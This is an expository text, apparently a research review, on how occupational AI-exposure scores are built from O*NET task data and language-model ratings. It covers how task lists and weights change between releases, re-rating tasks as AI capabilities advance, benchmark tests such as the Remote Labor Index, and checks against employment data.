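$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

- $G_c(r)$ is the rating that model $r$ gives to combination $c$ of a task and an occupation.
- $G_c^*$ is the true exposure.
- $b_c$ is an error that all the models share.
- $\delta_c(r)$ is an error typical of one company's models or of one version.
- $u_c(r)$ is an error specific to that model and that combination, including random variation between runs.

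Averaging many models shrinks $u$, and it also shrinks $\delta$ if the models come from different companies and generations. In the British data, differences between the combinations accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in a single rating and 96% of the variation in the average of all nine models. Because averaging leaves $b$ unchanged, the 96% measures how well the average would match that of a similar panel, and it counts any error the models share as true exposure.

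Language models could plausibly share an error because they learn from overlapping text, including years of articles about which jobs AI will affect. If those articles exaggerate the exposure of paralegals, nine models may repeat the exaggeration. The British index correlates about equally with the human and GPT-4 ratings from 2023, which suggests that the agreement is not limited to language models, but the human raters could have read the same articles.

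Records of AI use offer a partial outside check on the ratings. Within each occupation group, the activities that each of the nine models rated as more exposed also accounted for more Claude conversations. Henseke and colleagues warn that newer models may have learned from published accounts of how people use AI, in which case the check would not be fully independent. Timing people as they do the same task with and without AI would test the ratings more directly, since they are judgments of how much time AI saves.

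## How O*NET revises its own task lists and weights

An occupation's exposure score can change even if nobody rates its tasks again, because O*NET keeps editing the task lists and collecting new weights. The building inspector in the earlier example had a beta of 0.625 when all four tasks counted equally. If O*NET dropped the newsletter task because few inspectors write one, the beta would fall to 0.5 with the same ratings.

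### What each release changes

O*NET publishes a new database each quarter. The main update, in the third quarter, contains the results of the worker and expert surveys. The other releases mostly change things such as job titles, software lists and career interests. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists the changes in each release, and the table shows some recent ones.

| Release | Occupations updated | Changes to tasks |
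|---|---|---|
| 29.3 (May 2025) | 350 | New or revised drone tasks for 55 occupations |
| 30.0 (August 2025) | 218 | New task ratings for 78 occupations; emerging tasks for 30 |
| 30.1 (December 2025) | 923 | Revised task list for one occupation |
| 30.2 (February 2026) | 886 | None listed |
| 31.0 (August 2026) | 208 | New task ratings for 205 occupations; emerging tasks for 49 |

O*NET reports that in each year from 2022 to 2025 it updated all 923 occupations for which it collects data. But it counts an occupation as updated even if only its list of job titles is new, so these totals reveal little about changes to the tasks.

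Task weights can also come from parts of the database that look unrelated to tasks. In release 31.0, O*NET's analysts revised the links between tasks and detailed work activities for 205 occupations. A score built from activity ratings, such as Microsoft's, can change when the links do. Release 30.2 replaced the five job zones with four and reassigned 325 occupations. The IMF's complementarity adjustment uses job zones, so recomputing it with the new zones could change an occupation's adjusted exposure even if neither the job nor AI has changed.

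### How old the data can be

O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists how many occupations received new survey data in each main release. The average from 2016 to 2025 was about 97 a year, a pace at which surveying all of the roughly 900 occupations takes more than nine years. By the end of 2025, 119 occupations had received survey data only once since 2003. The 2026 release included new survey data for 208 occupations, the most of any release so far. According to *Supporting Statement Part A* (2021), a request for permission to continue the survey, the program gives priority to occupations with older data and to new or changing ones, as far as its annual budget allows.

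Every task statement in the database has a date and a source, so researchers can check the age of the data. According to O*NET OnLine's *Data Collection Information*, the public website also gives both for each type of data about an occupation.

The list of emerging tasks, which are new or reworded statements held for an occupation's next survey, is another sign of how long some occupations go between surveys. In February 2026, it still had four tasks for wind energy engineers dated July 2012, including "Design wind turbine components," so the occupation had apparently not been surveyed again in more than thirteen years. One entry for geothermal plant managers dated from July 2011.

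An exposure score published in 2026 may combine a current model's ratings with weights from 2012. Two occupations in the same release can also have task lists updated a decade apart, so part of the difference between their scores may come from when O*NET surveyed them.

Job advertisements are a more current source. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate Labor Market Data*, object to O\*NET's infrequent updates and small samples. They built open-source tools that find O\*NET tasks and other details in more than 155 million online job ads. Ads can show quickly that employers have started to mention a task, but employers write them to attract applicants and may leave out routine duties that fill much of the week.

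### How a task enters the list

Most new tasks come from survey respondents, who rate the listed tasks and can write in any that are missing. Analysts combine suggestions that several respondents share into one statement and publish it as an emerging task. In the occupation's next survey, workers rate the new task along with the others, and O*NET keeps it if at least 25% say it is relevant.

O*NET revised the first part of this procedure in 2025. _Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System_ (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how natural language processing software now does some of the review steps, which makes the work faster and identifies more emerging tasks. The change does not shorten the wait for the next survey.

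Exposure indexes built from O*NET's main task list leave out emerging tasks that are still waiting to be added. In August 2023, O*NET published "Write code to perform desired actions" as an emerging task for computer systems analysts, based on suggestions from people in the job. Language models are good at writing code, but in February 2026 the task was still waiting and had no importance or frequency rating. Tasks that AI has created, such as checking a model's output, may also wait years after workers suggest them.

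In release 31.0, O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* had only 338 entries.

### Finding drone tasks with GPT-4

In 2025, O*NET tried finding tasks by starting from a technology instead of an occupation. Lewis, Gregory and Morris (2025), in *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O*NET Database*, chose drones because the database had drone-related job titles but no tasks describing drone work.

Researchers gave GPT-4 the description and full task list of each of the 923 occupations and asked it for missing tasks, especially new ones. It suggested 9,366 tasks for less than $40. Screening these for drone-related topics and wording left 103 candidates. Two analysts removed 41, for reasons such as duplicating an existing task or describing work that the occupation was unlikely to do. Twelve drone experts, found through a college training program of the Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed the other 62 in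 four groups and judged 56 already relevant. After their review, O*NET published 53 new tasks and two revised ones.

The experts rated the tasks' importance at 4.39 out of 5 on average, close to the rating that bookkeeping clerks gave to reconciling bank records. That seems high for work that had been missing from every list. The experts knew drones but did not necessarily work as foresters, crime scene technicians or film directors, and specialists in a technology may overestimate how much other people's jobs depend on it. O*NET used their ratings only to decide which tasks to publish. The weights will come from people in each occupation when O*NET next surveys them.

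Lewis and colleagues present the project as a model for other topics. Most of GPT-4's suggestions were unrelated to drones, and some concerned subjects such as cybersecurity and 3D printing.

### How a task leaves

O*NET removes a task from an occupation's list if too few workers rate it relevant. Until 2024 the minimum was 10% of workers. Release 29.0 raised it to 25%, which affected the 80 occupations with new survey results that year. The new minimum also affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations that had no new survey results, so the rule alone changed their lists.

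How much a task revision changes an exposure score depends on the weights. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, 8 of them exposed, and loses two exposed tasks that 15% of workers do. With equal weights, its exposure falls from 40% to 33%. With weights based on how many workers do each task, the change would be much smaller, because the two tasks had low weights.

The number of tasks fell slowly from 19,695 in release 24.0 to 19,265 in release 27.2 and 18,796 in release 29.2, then rose to 18,838 in release 31.0. These are net changes, so they understate how many statements O*NET has added, removed or rewritten.

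### Matching old ratings to a new list

Eloundou and colleagues rated 19,265 tasks, the number in release 27.2. To use those ratings with release 31.0, a researcher has to match the two task lists, usually by O*NET's task ID numbers. Ratings for deleted tasks then have no match, and new tasks have no rating.

Suppose the new release drops the inspector's newsletter task and adds the task of answering applicants' emails. The 2023 ratings cover the other three tasks but not the new one, so the researcher has to decide how to handle it. The table gives the inspector's equal-weight beta under three choices.

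| Treatment of the new task | Beta |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.500 |
| Count it as not exposed | 0.375 |
| Rate it, and find that it is E1 | 0.625 |

Rating the new task gives the inspector the same score as the old list did, while either shortcut gives a lower one. But rating only the new tasks mixes a newer model's ratings with GPT-4's from 2023, and the two models may differ in how readily they rate a task as exposed.

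Rewording is harder to notice than a missing match. If a revised task keeps its ID, the old rating carries over to wording that the rater never saw. One revision pending in February 2026 changes "Review" to "Write and review" in the astronomers' task "Review scientific proposals and research papers." Since writing is on the rubric's list of things a language model can do unaided, the old rating could be too low. Another adds "negotiate" to a task of insurance appraisers, who already had to reach agreement with repair shops on costs. The job is probably the same, but the new word could lead a rater to choose E0, the class for work that needs a lot of human interaction.

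Matching tasks by exact text instead of ID loses ratings when O*NET rewords a task without any change in the work. In release 28.3, for example, O*NET revised tasks in 39 occupations to update the language about people with disabilities.

O*NET's occupations, task statements and other data can all change when it adopts a new occupational classification. In late 2020, release 25.1 moved O*NET to its 2019 taxonomy, adding 62 occupations and changing the codes, titles or descriptions of 345. It also added or updated task statements for 127 occupations. For 53 occupations, O*NET filled in other data, such as abilities and work activities, by combining the figures of one or more predecessors, and labeled them "Analyst - Transition" until a survey could replace them. Changes in those figures between two releases may reflect how O*NET combined the predecessors.

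The safest course is to state which O*NET release was used, use the same release for all scores being compared, and recompute the scores on another release as a check. O*NET keeps its past releases in a public archive.

### What changed between 2011 and 2025

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used old O*NET releases to study how jobs changed. They compared ratings of about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge rather than task lists. For each occupation, they multiplied the level required of each by its importance and calculated the change from 2011 to 2025. The AIOE gives abilities the same kind of weight, so the study bears directly on whether updating only the index's O*NET data would change it.

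The researchers measured AI's progress in two ways, using the best scores of AI companies' models on 383 benchmarks, matched to O*NET's descriptions by similarity of wording, and the number of publications about AI related to each ability, skill or area of knowledge. Within occupations, the requirements most exposed to AI rose more than the others. But total requirements shrank more in occupations that were more exposed overall, which the researchers interpret as jobs becoming narrower and more specialized. The rise in the most exposed requirements suggests that updated weights would raise AIOE scores somewhat, since both studies link AI closely to abilities such as understanding speech.

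Because O*NET updates occupations at different times, the researchers could not treat the data as a yearly series. They handled the problem in four steps:

- They averaged all the releases in a calendar year, partly because some updates contained erratic scores.
- They compared only the start and end of the period.
- If an occupation had no value for 2011 or 2025, they used the nearest available year within the period.
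- They dropped occupations last updated before 2013, whose data would show almost no change whatever had happened to the job.

These steps prevent the worst error, mistaking missing updates for stable jobs, but the periods measured still differ across occupations. An occupation last updated in 2015 stays in the sample, and its measured change stops there. The main releases from August 2023 to August 2025 gave new data on abilities and skills to only about 270 occupations, so most of the measured change must predate ChatGPT. That earlier change cannot be an effect of the language models whose benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025 form the first measure of AI progress.

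The level ratings may also have shifted because O*NET rewrote 89 of the examples that mark points on the level scales for abilities and skills in 2021. A rater who sees a different example may choose a different level for the same job.

### A British survey with the same questions each time

Britain's Skills and Employment Surveys avoid staggered updates by asking a new sample of workers about the same activities in each round. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) combined the 2017 and 2023–24 rounds with language models' ratings to build the Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI). The index uses the same 44 activities and 25% time-saving threshold as their nine-model study, and counts only time savings beyond those from existing tools.

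Each worker gets a separate score:

$$\text{GAISI}_i = \frac{\sum_k I_{ki} \, \big(P^{E1}_{ok} + 0.5 \, (P^{E2}_{ok} + P^{E3}_{ok})\big)}{\sum_k I_{ki}}$$

- $I_{ki}$ is the importance of activity $k$ to worker $i$, from 0 (not at all important) to 1 (essential).
- $P^{E1}_{ok}$, $P^{E2}_{ok}$ and $P^{E3}_{ok}$ are the probabilities, according to the model, that activity $k$ belongs to each exposure class in the worker's occupation group $o$.

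The researchers applied the same ratings to both rounds, so the average could change only if people reported different work or held different jobs. Average exposure rose by 1.8 percentage points, to about 40%. Nearly all of the increase came from faster employment growth in occupations that were already more exposed in 2017, rather than from changes within occupations.

Up-to-date employment figures therefore mattered much more in this period than up-to-date task profiles. This is somewhat reassuring for American researchers, who have new employment data every year but may have task lists that are ten years old. However, the activities in the British survey are broad. A worker whose emails now start as AI drafts may still rate writing short documents as essential, so the survey would show no change. The last interviews also took place in 2024, when many firms had barely begun to use language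 models.

### When AI removes a task from the list

Updating the task lists can make an occupation look less exposed because AI has already changed it, which is the same circular problem that updating time weights creates. If AI takes over a task so completely that workers stop doing it, they will eventually tell O*NET that the task is not relevant to their job, and O*NET will lower its weight or drop it.

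Suppose an occupation has ten core tasks, four of them exposed, and AI takes over two of the four.

| Workers who still call the two tasks relevant | Effect on the list | Exposure, core tasks counted double |
|---|---|---|
| At least 67% | None | 40% |
| 25% to 66% | Both become supplemental | 33% |
| Under 25% | O*NET drops both | 25% |

Although the ratings are the same in every row, the job AI has changed most gets the lowest score. An analyst comparing the two releases might conclude that this job was no longer at risk.

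The score would probably fall gradually. Workers who check an AI system's payroll may still say that payroll is relevant to their job and extremely important. How often they do the task themselves is likely to change first, so scores weighted by frequency would fall sooner than those weighted by importance. Adding checking as a new task could also raise the score again, if raters decide that AI can speed it up as well.

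An old task list can be more useful than a new one as a baseline for asking which jobs AI might change. O*NET's last survey results before release 27.2 came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, so language models had hardly affected the jobs on that list. The newest list is better for describing the work people do now.

Comparing the two lists shows which tasks have gone, but O*NET's task file has no field for the reason. A task that software has taken over therefore looks the same as one that fell below the higher relevance cutoff of 2024.

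## Re-rating tasks when AI capabilities change

A new O\*NET release updates the tasks and the weights, but the ratings of what AI can do stay the same until someone rates the tasks again. Most studies still use the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. Their raters imagined a language model that could not look anything up, used through a plain chat window.

Lund and colleagues traced these ratings through later work and found that some studies use them indirectly. For example, a 2026 analysis of career pathways by Heck and colleagues draws on two other studies that use the 2023 scores, so a reader can easily miss that the underlying ratings are three years old. Klein Teeselink and Carey used the beta scores as their main measure in a 2026 study of job postings in 39 countries. Mouchel and colleagues think the old scores are still in use partly because the original study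 wasn't designed to be repeated.

To show how far AI has advanced, Lund and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 126, and by 2026 the best models scored about 26% higher. That percentage depends on where the index's zero is set, so it doesn't mean that models can do 26% more tasks. To find out which tasks have changed class, someone has to rate them again.

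### Why E2 ratings date fastest

An E0 rating for laying roof tiles will probably hold for years, but an E2 rating may need revisiting sooner because it is a forecast about software. Within a few years, developers may have built that software or found it harder to build than the rater expected.

Much of what raters imagined in 2023 is now standard. Reading long documents and looking up current facts counted as E2 then. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (May 2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi point out that tasks which once needed custom software may now be directly exposed. The basic system in the updated rubric they used for their later index is an agent, a chatbot that can also plan and take actions. It can browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets, manage email and open a company's internal websites with the worker's own password. E2 now covers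 deeper connections, such as software that searches a company's databases while respecting each user's access rights.

The building inspector's search of permit records is a task of this kind. If an agent can now do the search through an ordinary browser, the task moves from E2 to E1. With core tasks counted double, the inspector's beta rises from 0.571 to 0.714. Alpha rises more, from 0.429 to 0.714, because it gives E2 tasks no weight. Zeta stays at 0.714 because it already counted the task in full, so a study that uses zeta won't capture this kind of progress.

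All three scores miss progress on tasks that were already E1, because the scale has no higher class.

### Why subtracting two vintages misleads

Subtracting the 2023 scores from newer ones may not show how much exposure has grown, because the difference combines the effects of changes in the AI system that raters imagine, the rubric's wording, the rater, the task list and the weights. The table applies hypothetical changes to the building inspector example one after another.

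| Change | Effect on the inspector's tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 ratings, core tasks doubled | | 0.571 |
| AI system: an agent replaces the chat window | Records search moves from E2 to E1 | 0.714 |
| Rubric: the slowest part of a task now decides its class | Newsletter, which is mostly interviews, moves from E1 to E0 | 0.571 |
| Rater: a stricter model | Report writing moves from E1 to E2 | 0.429 |
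| Task list: O\*NET drops the newsletter | Three tasks remain | 0.500 |
| Weights: time shares replace core labels | Site visits get two-thirds of the weight | 0.278 |

The score falls by half, although the only change in AI's abilities raised it. The size of that increase depends on the order of the steps. Re-rating the records search as E1 adds 0.143 when core tasks count double, but would add only 0.10 under time shares, because the search takes a fifth of the inspector's time.

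Ratings can also differ by chance. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are. In their May paper, Mouchel and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 while keeping the same simple prompt, and the model assigned a different label to more than 20% of tasks. Two sets of ratings could therefore differ on a fifth of the labels even if AI had not changed.

To separate these effects, use an overlap, in which one rater rates the same tasks twice, for the old AI system and for the new one, with the rubric, task list and weights held fixed. If the inspector scores 0.571 for the chat window and 0.714 for the agent, the difference comes from the change of system, apart from random variation.

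Overlaps can also isolate the effect of changing the rater. Yin and colleagues had newer models apply the 2023 rubric, including its description of the 2023 system, so differences in the ratings should come from the raters. But the newer models' training data include text about later products, so they may credit the 2023 system with abilities it never had. This problem affects any overlap in which a current model rates an older technology.

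### Four stages of AI, one set of tasks

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built an index around such an overlap. Three language models rated the same work for four stages of AI, and only the description of the AI changed between stages. The researchers assigned two dates to each stage after the first: when a product first became widely available and when people began to use such products widely at work.

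| Stage | First product | Wide use at work | Mean exposure, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before ChatGPT | | | 12 |
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| Agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

O\*NET's tasks often combine different kinds of work, so the researchers first had a language model split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each subtask's share of the task's time. They did this once and gave every rater the same subtasks at every stage, so changes in the score cannot come from dividing the work differently.

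The raters answered three questions about each subtask. They estimated how much of the time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether people keep an advantage in it, for example because it needs physical presence, trust or legal authority. The researchers averaged the answers over each task's time and combined them:

$$E = \frac{A + B + (100 - C)}{3}$$

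- $E$ is the task's exposure at one stage, from 0 to 100.
- $A$ is the percentage of the task's time that AI could save.
- $B$ is the percentage of the task that AI could complete alone.
- $C$ is the percentage of the task in which people keep an advantage.

Suppose the raters think a chatbot could save 20% of the time on the permit search and complete none of it alone, and that people keep an advantage in 60% of it. The task's score is (20 + 0 + 40) ÷ 3 = 20. If an agent could save 60% of the time and complete 80% of the task, leaving people an advantage in 20%, the score would rise to (60 + 80 + 80) ÷ 3 ≈ 73.

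Under this formula, a task that AI cannot speed up at all can still score 33 if the raters see no particular human advantage in it. Scores on this scale are also not comparable with the 2023 scores, because a mean of 45 out of 100 and a mean beta of 0.34 measure different things. The series is useful for comparing its own stages with one another.

The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% at the chatbot stage to 41% at the agent stage. The gaps between occupations also widened. From the first stage to the last, computer programmers gained 65 points and medical transcriptionists gained 58, while dishwashers and roofers gained about 9 each.

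The design does not remove every effect of the rater. Of the three models, GPT gave the highest scores for the oldest technology and the lowest for agents, and Claude did the reverse. Subtracting one stage's scores from another's removes a rater's tendency to score high or low only if that tendency is the same at every stage. Here it varies, and the models' ratings differ most on how much agents have added, which is also the change for which new ratings are most needed.

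Dominski and colleagues compared the scores for 141 occupations with a survey by Bick and colleagues that asked American workers whether they use generative AI at work.

| Exposure measure | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|
| Score for machine learning before ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| Score for chatbots | 0.40 |
| Score for agents | 0.57 |
| Change from the first stage to agents | 0.71 |
| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
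| 2023 ratings, with E2 tasks counted in full (zeta) | 0.73 |
| Language-modeling version of the AIOE | 0.70 |

The three-year-old ratings predict who uses AI about as well as the change in the new scores does. With 141 occupations, differences of a few hundredths mean little. The old ratings therefore rank occupations by likely AI use better than their age suggests. They cannot show how much exposure has grown, or when, because they cover only one stage.

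The index already has more than one version. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Dominski and Lee that uses five stages instead of four. Subtracting a score in the 2025 paper from one in the 2026 paper therefore produces the same mixture of changes that the index avoids internally.

### A full set of new ratings in 2026

Mouchel and colleagues re-rated all 18,796 tasks in O\*NET release 30.2 for their November 2026 index. They kept the four classes and the 50% threshold but updated the AI system in the rubric. Their seven open models used the longer prompt described earlier and rated each task by its slowest part. For each task, the models also received up to five passages of evidence about what current AI can do, which a search program selected from about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts.

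The largest change was in E2 and E3, the classes for tasks that need added software or image abilities. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in these classes in 2023, while the new models put between 12% and 24% there. Six of the seven new models rated more tasks E1 than GPT-4 had, so the new models were not uniformly stricter.

The next table shows how the tasks in each group of 2023 labels are now classified. It is based on the calibrated version of the index, which combines the seven models using weights fitted to records of Claude use.

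| GPT-4's label in 2023 | Now E0 | Now E2 or E3 | Now E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| E1 | 21.2% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| E2 | 41.2% | 40.8% | 18.0% |

Nearly all the E0 labels stayed the same, but most of the E2 labels changed. Tasks that rose from E2 to E1 include market research analysts gathering data on competitors' prices and judges reading court documents. Tasks that fell from E2 to E0 include presenting cases to juries and negotiating collective agreements. The 2023 rater apparently imagined tools that would halve the time these tasks take, but the new raters found no sign of such tools in the news and research passages.

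Records of Claude use give this sorting some support. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated E2, people had used Claude for 26% of those that rose to E1 and for about 13% of the rest. This check is not fully independent because the researchers had fitted the combined score to the same records, although a fit with only seven weights could do little to memorize individual tasks. They could not check the 170 tasks that rose out of E0, because the feasibility filter sets observed exposure to zero for every task that GPT-4 rated E0.

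Some occupations moved a long way.

| Occupation | 2023 score | 2026 score, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Speech recognition has not become worse since 2023, so the fall in court reporters' exposure rating must come from how the new raters judged the work. Mouchel and colleagues note that the largest cuts were in occupations with physical limits or live interaction. A court reporter has to attend the whole hearing, and a rater who looks for the slowest part of the job will probably focus on that. The rise in paralegals' rating is easier to connect with better AI, since agents can now work through files and websites that a chat window could not reach.

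Mouchel and colleagues warn that their comparison with 2023 reflects changes in the rubric, the models and the prompt. The seven models' mean task score was above GPT-4's 0.348 with the shorter prompt and below it with the longer one, so the choice of prompt determined whether exposure appeared to rise or fall.

### How the E2 weight changes the trend

The weight given to E2 tasks affects the result just as much. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5 at different E2 weights. Both 2026 columns include the evidence. The uncalibrated version takes a plain average of the seven models.

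| E2 weight | 2023 ratings | 2026, uncalibrated | 2026, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The uncalibrated index shows the number of exposed workers more than doubling since 2023 if E2 tasks have a weight of zero, and falling by a third if they have a weight of one, using the same task labels. The usual weight of one half is close to the point where the trend reverses, so the two versions of the new index show opposite trends.

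The new ratings depend less on the weight given to E2 tasks. As the weight goes from 0 to 1, the 2023 count grows more than thirteenfold, while the uncalibrated 2026 count grows by a factor of 3.5. The 2026 count grows less because fewer tasks are in E2.

### A circular step in the calibration

The calibrated version has a circularity that Mouchel and colleagues call deliberate. A zero in the Claude records has less influence on the fit when the seven models rate the task as exposed, so the ratings affect how much weight is given to the data used to correct them.

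To see how much this mattered, they repeated the fit with every zero at full influence. The number of workers in highly exposed occupations fell from 30.1 million to 26.2 million, but the match with usage across occupations stayed the same, so the usage data gave no basis for choosing between the two figures. The uncalibrated version avoids the problem because it doesn't use the records.

The news articles come from 47 English-language outlets, many of them business and technology publications, which report far more on AI in offices than in workshops. Mouchel and colleagues advise reading a low score for physical work as a lack of documented uses, not as a sign that the work is safe from change. The new labels also lack an outside human check.

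### The case for regular revision

Lund and colleagues want exposure measures to be "updated, versioned, and validated rather than fixed at a single point." In their May paper, Mouchel and colleagues similarly argued that scores used for policy should rest on outside evidence, that readers should be able to inspect the reasoning behind them, and that researchers should recheck the scores regularly.

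The main evidence was a comparison of ratings made with and without news and research passages. Changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels with the passages, compared with more than 20% without them. This stability makes revision more practical because a change in a label is less likely to be noise. The labels can still be wrong, since a rater can repeat the same mistake every time.

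In the May paper, human and AI judges preferred the ratings with evidence in over 72% of the cases where the two sets differed. In November, the researchers disclosed a later round of comparisons with the 2023 ratings but did not count it as evidence, partly because they had picked tasks on which their own label had a visible advantage.

The May paper also treated scores closer to Claude usage as more realistic. That works for a measure of current adoption, but a measure of capability should be higher than usage of a single product. The November paper calls such usage a lower bound.

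Mouchel and colleagues built a pipeline to update their ratings, which publishes dated releases and keeps the old ones. It re-rates a task only if the five best passages about it have changed. As long as the models and the rubric stay the same, most labels will carry over and researchers can compare two releases task by task. A new rubric would require re-rating every task. The pipeline takes only one answer from each model per task, and the researchers did not measure how much answers vary between runs, so some labels may change by chance when new articles trigger another rating.

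### Testing AI on the work itself

All of these ratings are still judgments about descriptions of tasks. Another way to follow AI's progress is to have it do the work, as Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did with freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*, the test mentioned earlier. The test has 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's summary, also titled *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that a professional takes about 11.5 hours on the median project and earns $200 for it.

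Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same brief. A project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from July 2026, which predate the newest models.

| AI system | Projects automated | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best system when the test came out, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
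| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best score rose sixfold in less than a year. Fable 5's score, based on 240 projects, has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, which could be due to chance.

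Even in this series, the models were not all tested under the same conditions. The three newest ran in stronger agent software than the earlier ones, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety does not report how an older model would do in the same setup, so some of the improvement may come from the setup.

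Human evaluation on the test is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average for four earlier models matched the human result of about 3%. On newer models, the judge still got the ranking almost right, but its scores were much too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. A language model used to re-rate tasks can therefore be badly wrong about how capable new AI systems are, even if it was calibrated on earlier ones.

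One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The brief asked for images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. The agent delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using such software.

### Why test scores do not convert into labels

An AI system that often fails to finish a project can still save a person a lot of time, so a test result can't simply replace a rater's guess.

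The median project shows that test results and labels are only loosely connected. Suppose an agent attempts an 11.5-hour project and succeeds 15.8% of the time, and a person spends one hour checking the result.

- If failed attempts are worthless and the person starts over, the expected time is 1 + 0.842 × 11.5, or about 10.7 hours. The saving is 7%.
- If a failed attempt still halves the remaining work, the expected time is 1 + 0.842 × 5.75, or about 5.8 hours. The saving is 49%, almost exactly at the threshold for exposure.

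A clearly unexposed task and one on the border of exposure can have the same test score. The label depends on how useful the failed attempts are, which the test does not record.

The score is also an average over many projects. A rate of 15.8% could mean that the agent always succeeds at about one kind of project in six, or that it succeeds about one time in six at every kind. Only the first case would justify different labels for different tasks. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human completion time rose, so a project's length doesn't help identify which tasks an agent can do. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

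Coverage is another obstacle, because the 240 projects are all remote work, while many of O\*NET's more than 18,000 tasks are done in kitchens, in hospitals and on building sites. A freelance project may combine several of these tasks, and most tasks appear in no project. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this test, GDPval and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness. But the test tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas an employee often has to work out what the brief should be, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital job from start to finish.

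A passing score would not determine a task's exposure class either. The agents in the Remote Labor Index had professional design programs and a critic that checked their drafts. A rater who imagines a general-purpose agent might rate the same task E2 because it needs this added software.

Tests can still show that an E0 rating is wrong, though a low success rate doesn't settle which rating is right. In the example above, if the agent succeeded at least 59% of the time, a person would save at least half the time even if every failed attempt were useless.

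## Testing the scores against employment data

Researchers can use employment records to check whether highly exposed occupations have fared differently from the rest, which tests of AI capability such as the Remote Labor Index don't measure. Even if they have, the scores may reflect something other than exposure to AI, because these occupations also share other traits, such as college-educated workers and work that people can do from home.

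### Frey and Osborne's forecast

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford made the best-known early forecast, released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. With other machine-learning researchers, they labeled about a tenth of 702 occupations as either fully automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O\*NET ratings, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They chose these ratings because they expected work to be harder to automate if it involved handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, or reading and influencing people.

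Frey and Osborne's model gave every occupation a probability of automation, and occupations above 0.7 held about 47% of US jobs. Frey and Osborne gave no date by which those jobs would disappear, so employment data from any single period can't show whether they were right.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compares Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment changes from 2019 to 2024. It starts with the 80 occupations that Tomlinson and colleagues listed as most and least suited to Copilot, and matches 70 of them to the probabilities. The medians in the table are calculated from the changes the paper lists for each occupation.

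| Probability of automation | Occupations | Mean change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.69) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low (under 0.30) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

Low-risk occupations did best, as the forecast implies, but the moderate group lost more on average than the high-risk group. This is only because employment of fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk mean would be about −6%. The low-risk mean is also sensitive to one occupation. Prosthodontists, a small dental specialty that grew by 55%, add 3 percentage points to it, and half of the low-risk occupations shrank. The means give every occupation equal weight, however many people work in it.

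The result weakly supports the forecast's rough ordering. The sample leaves out occupations in the middle of the Copilot ranking, and the period includes the pandemic. The reasoning behind some probabilities also looks outdated. Frey and Osborne gave writers a probability of 0.04 and editors 0.06 because they doubted that machines could be creative, yet both occupations are now among the most suited to Copilot. From 2019 to 2024, employment rose 4% for writers and fell 1% for editors.

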